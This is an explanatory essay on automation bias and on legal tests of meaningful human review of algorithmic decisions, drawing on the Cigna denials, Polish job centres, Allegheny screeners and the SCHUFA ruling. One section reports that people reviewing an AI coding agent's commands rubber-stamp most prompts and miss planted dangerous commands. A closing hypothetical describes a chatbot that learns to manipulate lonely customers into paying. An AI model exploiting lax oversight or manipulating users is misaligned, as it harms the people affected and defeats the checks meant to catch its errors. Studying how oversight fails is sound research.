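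*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a later study, includes that comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called such scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Thirty readings per group are too few to show that the AI's mistakes don't influence experts, and such mistakes did influence the experts in the mammogram experiment.

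Similar results come from other kinds of images. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but misled them on hard cases. A warning is therefore a weak remedy, and a tool can improve average results while making some errors harder to catch.

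Researchers can easily overcount automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, records automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matches the AI's wrong suggestion, but some trainees would have given the same wrong answer on their own. The aneurysm study avoids this problem because it includes readings made without the AI.

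Someone who changes their mind after consulting an AI has not necessarily deferred to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output and gave reasons for any change. When they changed the rating, they reported about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A trainee who looks again and sees a shadow she had missed has made a decision. If the AI merely agrees with her, she learns something from that only if it is reliable and its mistakes are different from hers.

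### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, a large American health insurer, rejected claims. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna had a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for each illness, and a program called PXDX flagged claims that didn't match. Former employees said that the company's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

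According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 in the two months.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of the denials. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test because it was not "medically necessary", although the test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that the test had been justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal against a PXDX denial, so the number of successful appeals would be a poor measure of how many denials were wrong.

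Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews come after treatment, so they don't stop anybody from receiving care. A spokesperson told the trade publication Becker's that the company "categorically" disagreed with the description. When two members sued over the system in California, Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable", The Hospitalist reports.

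Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about the figures. If they are right, the doctors' approval was nominal for almost every claim, because nobody can compare a patient's history with a diagnosis in 1.2 seconds, especially without opening the file. This doesn't show that most of the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, who led the team that built the system, said that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny and that no doctor or nurse reviewed them.

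Cigna made the real decisions when it wrote the list. In 2014 its officials considered adding a test for nerve damage that the company had been paying for without review. They estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added it. The program that applied the list was no more an agent than a thermometer. When human approval is nominal, the decision can thus lie with the people who wrote the rules rather than with the person who signs or the software.

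Giving reviewers more time may not be enough. A later ProPublica article, republished by the campaign group PNHP, reports that Cigna's dashboards listed a target of four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. That is 200 times as long as 1.2 seconds, but medical directors still complained that they couldn't do the job well in that time.

### Clerks who rarely changed a profile

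Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups. It scored each person on 24 pieces of information, such as age, disability and interview answers, and the group determined what help the person could apply for. People in the third group, about a third of the total, could get very little help.

The government intended the program to advise, and clerks could reject its result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, according to early statistics, they did so in just under 1% of cases. This was mostly because they lacked time to consider cases in detail, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018) adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's group.

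The low override rate would be reassuring if the program had been nearly always right. But if it put even one person in 20 into the wrong group, the clerks corrected at most a fifth of those errors. Their approval also didn't mean that they valued the result. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

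But the override rate may also understate the clerks' influence. They conducted the interviews and matched each person's replies to fixed lists, such as the 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work, so a clerk could affect the score before the program calculated it. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) says that some clerks adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person, while for many others the computer was the ultimate decision-maker. The national average of one override in 100 includes both groups.

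By early 2018 the government had admitted that the system had problems. The Constitutional Court ruled against it later that year because the government, not parliament, had decided which data the system could use. The government then moved to abolish it.

### Users who approve 97% of prompts

Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, can run commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it first shows the command and asks for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accept 93% of these prompts and describes the result as "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic notes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful user would also approve most of them.

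The company therefore planted errors. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which was set up not to run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

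Somebody who refused 3% of all prompts at random would catch 3% of the dangerous ones. The testers caught 17% at first, but after 50 prompts they caught only 5%, which is not much better than refusing at random. The comparison is rough, because the 3% comes from ordinary users and the 5% from testers. Showing people fewer prompts would probably help, but even fresh testers missed about five in six of the dangerous ones.

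Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and a programmer might look harder at a command that could delete her own work. Real users, though, start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips the approval prompts.

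The same users are much more critical when Claude Code shows them a plan, rejecting 39% of them. A plan describes in ordinary language what the assistant is about to do, arrives less often than a permission prompt, and concerns what the user cares about. The difference shows that the habit of clicking "approve" depends on the question and isn't a fixed trait of the users. It doesn't show that they catch 39% of dangerous plans, because a user may reject a safe plan for being too elaborate.

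### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that uses official records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. When the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, the screen displays "mandatory", and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

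The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros by mistake, so the program had shown some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the screeners did.

The screeners took the program into account but didn't follow it blindly. Before it was introduced, they sent 58% of the cases it would have labelled "mandatory" for investigation, and afterwards they sent 71%. They sent 66% of the cases in which the screen showed "mandatory", and 57% of those in which it showed the label by mistake.

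They did best when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The results support their judgement, since more than half of the underestimated cases they sent on led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other cases in that range. They usually didn't react when the score was too high, except in the highest group.

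The finding is only partly encouraging, because the screeners avoided many errors of omission but still investigated 57% of the families the program had wrongly labelled. A label counted as wrong if the score differed from what the program would have calculated with correct data, so the comparison doesn't cover cases in which the program worked as designed but misjudged a family.

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied transcripts of child welfare workers' discussions. The workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. If that is typical, a wrong middle score, such as 10, will do little harm, but a wrong extreme score, such as 20, may do a lot.

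### Judges who departed from risk scores

American judges also don't simply obey a program's recommendations. In many courts, a program estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or to miss the trial, and the judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that judges in several places frequently detained people despite recommendations to release them. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

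De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study with a similar result in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was Black. In Maryland, people had made mistakes in calculating some recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discount ones that were mistakenly high.

These judges were making decisions, and an auditor who looked only at the override rate would have been satisfied. But in Green's reading of the studies, many of their overrides made the outcome worse. Whether a reviewer is still deciding is therefore a separate question from whether the reviewer's decisions improve on the software's. Planted errors help answer both questions if the auditor also counts the good recommendations the reviewer rejects.

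### What differed

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the call screeners' access to other evidence was a key factor. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, where a family's history was correct even while the program was reading it as zero. They had time to look, and they had learned the job before the program existed, so they knew how to judge a family from the records alone. Cigna's doctors had no file in front of them, according to the former employees, and the Polish clerks had little time.

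Experience seems to matter in the hospital studies too, where the least experienced readers were the easiest to mislead. This could become a problem as older staff retire. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners who have only ever worked with the score will resist a wrong one as well, but they can't tell from their data.

Formal barriers to dissent may matter less than expected. The call screeners needed a supervisor's approval to drop "mandatory" cases, and they still dropped a third of them. The Polish clerks could reject a profile themselves but worried about what would happen to them afterwards. A supervisor who routinely agrees to reasonable requests probably deters dissent less than one who punishes mistakes.

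The difference between diagnosis and forecasting might also explain some of the contrast. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a fact to find, such as whether a scan shows an aneurysm. Research on forecasts, such as whether a defendant will return to court, more often finds the opposite problem, called algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a program after seeing it make mistakes. But the Polish program also made a kind of forecast about who could find work, and the clerks nearly always accepted it.

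None of these comparisons isolates a cause, because the workplaces differ in many ways at once. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish job centres, concludes that policy, organisation, professional culture and technology all shape whether frontline staff can oversee a program. Separating these factors would take an experiment, such as one that gave some clerks ten more minutes per case and promised others that nobody would punish them for overriding the program.

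### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, a term courts and regulators have had to define. Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies assign to them. Second, the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt faulty programs, because everyone assumes that a person will catch the mistakes.

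The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, acknowledged that a commercial risk score was imperfect but allowed judges to use it in sentencing if they exercised discretion. The score's developer also accepted that it could be wrong and said staff should be encouraged to override it. If a judge then follows a wrong score, the developer can say she should have overridden it. Green argues that responsibility ends up with the person who had the least influence over the program. In London, police officers who were supposed to check a facial recognition system's matches believed them three times as often as they were correct, so requiring an officer to confirm every match would have changed little.

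The argument depends on how often reviewers fail. If most reviewers were like Anna, the public would be right to feel reassured. Green mentions the Allegheny County result but thinks other evidence outweighs it. Part of the argument would hold even if he had weighed the evidence wrongly, because a law that requires only that a person review each case gives the same permission to an office of reviewers like Anna as to an office of reviewers like Ben.

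Green doesn't want governments to hand the decisions over to software. He proposes that an agency explain in writing why a program suits the task and give evidence that the planned human review works. The public should be able to examine and approve this explanation before the agency uses the program. In his view, human review can't make a program acceptable if the program is untrustworthy or violates people's rights.

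Defenders of oversight reply that organisations can design review to work. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists measures such as training, a clear interface, explanations of the system's outputs, and reviewers with suitable expertise and intentions in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). These measures are sensible, but the evidence for some of them is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Facebook's news feed in which explanations helped people understand how the system worked but not judge whether its output was correct. They also cite evidence that explanations can mislead. Holding people accountable for their decisions has a better record, having reduced automation bias in experiments.

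The results from Allegheny County measure the combined performance of the screeners and the program. Before the program was introduced, 37% of investigations led to services for the family or to a link with an already open case. Afterwards 44% did, although the screeners investigated about the same share of calls. There was no control group, so something else may have caused part of the improvement. The figures also don't show how much of it came from the screeners and how much from the score.

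Green and his critics could agree on a test. Before an agency starts using a program, it could plant a hundred wrong recommendations among several thousand right ones and publish how many wrong ones the reviewers caught and how many right ones they rejected. The agency would have to repeat the test every year or two, because the software will change, the reviewers will get used to it, and eventually none of them will remember doing the job without it.

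## When the law treats advice as an automated decision

Many laws restrict decisions that a machine makes on its own. These laws are easy to avoid if a person only has to sign at the end. A bank whose software refuses loans could hire a clerk to click "confirm" on every refusal. The bank would treat its applicants as before, but they would lose the rights the law gives people refused by a machine. A company that sells credit scores has an even simpler defence, because it never refuses anybody a loan. Legislators, regulators and courts have therefore had to work out what a person must do for a decision to count as human, and when advice already counts as the decision.

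### The European rule

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 covers a case if three conditions hold together:

- There is a decision about a person.
- The decision is based solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate people or to predict, for example, their health or ability to pay.
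- The decision has a legal effect, such as the loss of housing benefit, or affects the person in a similarly significant way, as when a website automatically refuses a credit application.

Article 22 forbids such decisions even if the person never complains, but it has exceptions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

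In 2017, the EU's national data protection authorities wrote that a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" (Article 29 Working Party, *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, revised February 2018). If an employee routinely applies whatever the software produces and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data.

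These criteria fit the evidence on reviewers fairly well, since the Allegheny call screeners had other records to consult and Cigna's doctors reportedly didn't open the files. But the criteria describe the reviewer's position and don't require anyone to measure whether she catches errors. The guidelines also treat a recommendation as a step before the decision, and they leave open who has decided when one company produces the recommendation and another acts on it.

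### A score that was already a decision

A woman in Germany, whom the court papers call OQ, applied for a loan. The lender refused after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that sells credit information. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan by grouping them with people who have similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as those people did.

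OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its customers, and that they made the decisions. This is essentially Karnofsky's argument about tools, applied to a company instead of a program.

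The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU said yes in December 2023. Its judgment, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), goes through the conditions of Article 22 in turn:

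1. The GDPR doesn't define "decision". The judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating somebody's creditworthiness as a probability.
2. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question from Wiesbaden concerned a score that a computer had calculated automatically.
3. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases". The score therefore affects the consumer significantly.

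The judges concluded that when a score plays "a determining role" in whether a bank lends, calculating the score is already the decision. The agency has therefore made the decision before the bank's employee acts, and her signature can't turn it into a human decision. Her conduct matters only as evidence of how strongly the bank relies on the score.

The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA. She could ask the bank, but a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. Under the judgment, SCHUFA has to explain its own calculation, and it may calculate a score only if an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided an exception, because that law regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

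A commentator on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023) finds it less clear that a score is a decision, and observes that the judgment's conclusion rests on a factual finding about how lenders behave. So if one bank refuses almost everyone with a low score and another treats the score as one of ten factors, SCHUFA makes a decision about the first bank's customers but perhaps not about the second's, although it runs the same calculation for both. This result is odd, but less so given Tallinn's "master" program, where the effect of an output also depended on what received it. However, an agency may not know how lenders use its scores, so it may not know whether it is complying with the law.

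### What the company has to explain

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had judged her credit standing insufficient. A court there found that the agency had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR requires for automated decisions.

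In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU held that the information a person can require includes an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The judges suggested that a company might instead tell her how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill.

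Dun & Bradstreet, like SCHUFA, wanted to protect its trade secrets. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or a court, which will weigh both sides' interests. The company can't decide the matter itself by refusing to answer, as SCHUFA had tried to do with OQ.

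### What Uber's reviewers did

Drivers asked Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, for information about automated decisions that affected them, including decisions to close accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber, unlike the credit agencies, said that people checked its software's results, with its Risk team in Kraków investigating by hand every case the software flagged as possible fraud.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this defence, which Fountain Court Chambers notes a lower court had accepted. Uber had not shown that the investigations were much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to the summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court had no examples of drivers whom the team had contacted after a first warning and a temporary block, and no figure for how many there were.

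The judges therefore expected the company to prove that its reviews were real, and employing many reviewers was not enough. They looked for evidence of a genuine investigation, such as a conversation with the driver. This is weaker evidence than a test with planted errors, because a reviewer can phone a driver and then close the account regardless of what the driver says. But a court can ask for records of such conversations years later, when it is too late to run that test.

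BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had wrongly rejected three drivers' requests, while a fourth driver had not sufficiently shown that Uber had done so. In the two companies' cases, the court counted other processes besides account closures as automated decisions, including allocating rides and calculating a "fraud probability score". A Dutch court had thus treated a score as a decision eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, although here the company that calculated the score also used it.

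### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and Parliament has since replaced Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Under the new rules, which came fully into force in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which cases qualify.

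The Act also changed the rules for decisions that count as automated. A British company may now automate most significant decisions if it informs people and lets them comment, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. The UK regulator, quoted in the law firm blog Inside Privacy, described the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards". If a bank can pass off a token human review as meaningful, its customers lose those safeguards.

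The regulator, then called the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance in March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should assess each decision while she can still change it, have the authority to do so, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take the relevant data into account. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement either.

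This guidance may still change. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026) still lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator must also write a code of practice that courts have to take into account, but the code will probably not take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

Some of the draft's examples bear directly on systems that only produce information. The ICO considers it a solely automated decision when a video service recommends films based on what someone has watched. Such a decision usually falls outside the rules only because its effect on the viewer is too small. The ICO thinks a children's game that profiles its players and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing probably does have a significant effect, because it manipulates their choices.

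A shop's payment system that rejects certain cards, on the other hand, does not make a decision, because it applies a simple rule that a person set in advance. The EU guidelines seem to draw the line differently, because they count speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as automated decisions. Cigna's program compared claims with a list. If a British insurer could argue that such a program only applies a rule set by a person, the safeguards might not cover hundreds of thousands of refusals. The regulator could reply that matching a patient's diagnosis with a treatment involves evaluating personal information.

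The 2025 Act sets a much weaker test of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. A clerk who approves everything in one second has had that opportunity, so her approval would satisfy this test but not the one for everybody else.

### Other places to draw the line

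California's privacy regulator finalised rules in 2025 for technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Software does this if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is similar to the European guidelines. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply.

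The original version of Colorado's AI law, which legislators passed in 2024 and later amended, covered software that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, such as whether someone gets a job or a loan. An output could qualify if it helped make the decision and could change the outcome, even if a person reviewed it carefully.

Australia uses a similarly wide test to impose a lighter duty. From 10 December 2026, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies that they use certain computer programs to make or inform decisions about people. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) explains that the program must be "substantially and directly related" to the decision, and that a program can meet this standard if it is a key factor in a human's decision. A company can't avoid such a test by adding a human reviewer, even a careful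 one. But the test also covers a lot of useful advice that people check properly, so it would be a poor basis for a ban.

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require developers of such systems, including most credit-scoring software, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people should be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 14 doesn't classify decisions. It makes human review a duty, whereas under Article 22 of the GDPR review can be a way to avoid the restrictions. Green's objection applies to both, because people may still oversee a system badly when its design lets them do it well.

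The European Commission's digital omnibus proposal of November 2025 would also change Article 22. Under the 2018 guidelines, automation isn't "necessary" for a contract if an equally effective and less intrusive method exists. The proposal would let companies rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. That would make full automation easier to justify and give companies less reason to pretend that a person was involved.

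### A loan officer who follows the score 97 times in 100

Suppose that a credit agency sends a bank a score for every applicant, and the bank's policy is to lend above a certain score. A loan officer makes the final decision. In 100 cases she follows the score 97 times. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the agency's calculation is a decision if low scores lead to refusals in almost all cases, and the figure of 97 doesn't show whether they do:

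| Applicants with low scores | The three exceptions | Low scorers she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | She lends to three low scorers | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| 10 | She lends to three low scorers | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| 10 | She refuses three high scorers | 10 of 10 (100%) |

A court would have no trouble calling 100% "almost all cases", and it might accept 92.5%, but hardly 70%.

Even a figure of 100% wouldn't prove that she relies on the score, because she and the agency may both be reacting to the same missed payments. The bank could find out by hiding the score in a random sample of files. If she refuses nearly as many low scorers without seeing their scores, the score makes little difference to her decisions. The CJEU didn't need to distinguish agreement from reliance, because it accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding that low scores lead to refusals.

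For the bank's own decision, most of the tests depend on how the loan officer works. She might read each applicant's payslips and bank statements, phone the applicant if something is unclear, and be free to lend despite a poor score. Or she might see only the score and have a minute for each case. Either way, she follows the score 97 times.

| Test | If she studies each file | If she sees only the score |
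|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, for the bank's decision | Human decision | Solely automated |
| SCHUFA, for the agency's score | A decision if the bank still draws strongly on it | Very probably a decision |
| UK, "meaningful human involvement" | Human decision | Solely automated |
| UK, intelligence services | Not entirely automated | Not entirely automated |
| California, "substantially replaces" | Doesn't replace her | Replaces her |
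| Colorado's 2024 text, "substantial factor" | Probably covered | Covered |
| Australia, "substantially and directly related" | Covered if the score is a key factor | Covered |

Some of these laws wouldn't apply to an ordinary bank loan, so their rows only show how the tests work. One governs the intelligence services, which don't lend money, and California's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks hold.

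Under the EU tests, a single loan application can involve two decisions. If the officer studies each file but the bank still draws strongly on the score, the agency has made an automated decision and the bank has made a human one. The applicant can then demand that the agency explain the score, but she has no right under Article 22 to contest the bank's refusal.

In borderline cases the bank's records would probably matter most. In 2019 the UK regulator wanted companies to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, because their decisions may count as solely automated, according to Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog. Under this approach, 97 agreements in 100 are a reason to look more closely. The officer's notes on those 97 cases may then be more informative than her three disagreements, since she could have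 picked those three at random.

### Responsibility without agency

These rules determine who has to answer to the applicant. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the loan officer has formal authority in both versions of her day, and most of the tests check whether she also has real authority. If she doesn't, the bank owes the applicant whatever rights the law attaches to an automated decision. If the agency's score plays the determining role, the agency also owes the applicant an explanation.

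None of the tests determines whether the software is an agent. In the SCHUFA judgment, the party responsible for the decision is a company, which can answer letters and obey court orders. The judges didn't ask whether the scoring formula selects its outputs for their effects. It almost certainly doesn't, since it would produce the same scores if banks started lending to people with low ones. Calculating a score can still legally count as a decision.

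A system can also be an agent when the law may not treat what it does as a decision. A chatbot might learn to choose its words so that lonely customers keep paying for a subscription. It would be an agent in Bengio and colleagues' sense, but a court might struggle to find a decision about the customer, who signed up and pays voluntarily. The UK regulator's example of the children's game suggests that data protection law could reach such a case if the effect on the customer were serious enough. Because the test would be the size of the effect, a company that caused it by accident could face the same duties.

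SCHUFA's defence resembled Karnofsky's position, but its failure doesn't refute him. The judges rejected the defence largely because people like OQ would otherwise have had nobody to ask for an explanation. Someone who thinks these systems are tools rather than agents can accept the judgment in full, just as a court can hold a manufacturer liable for a faulty ladder without concluding that the ladder acted.
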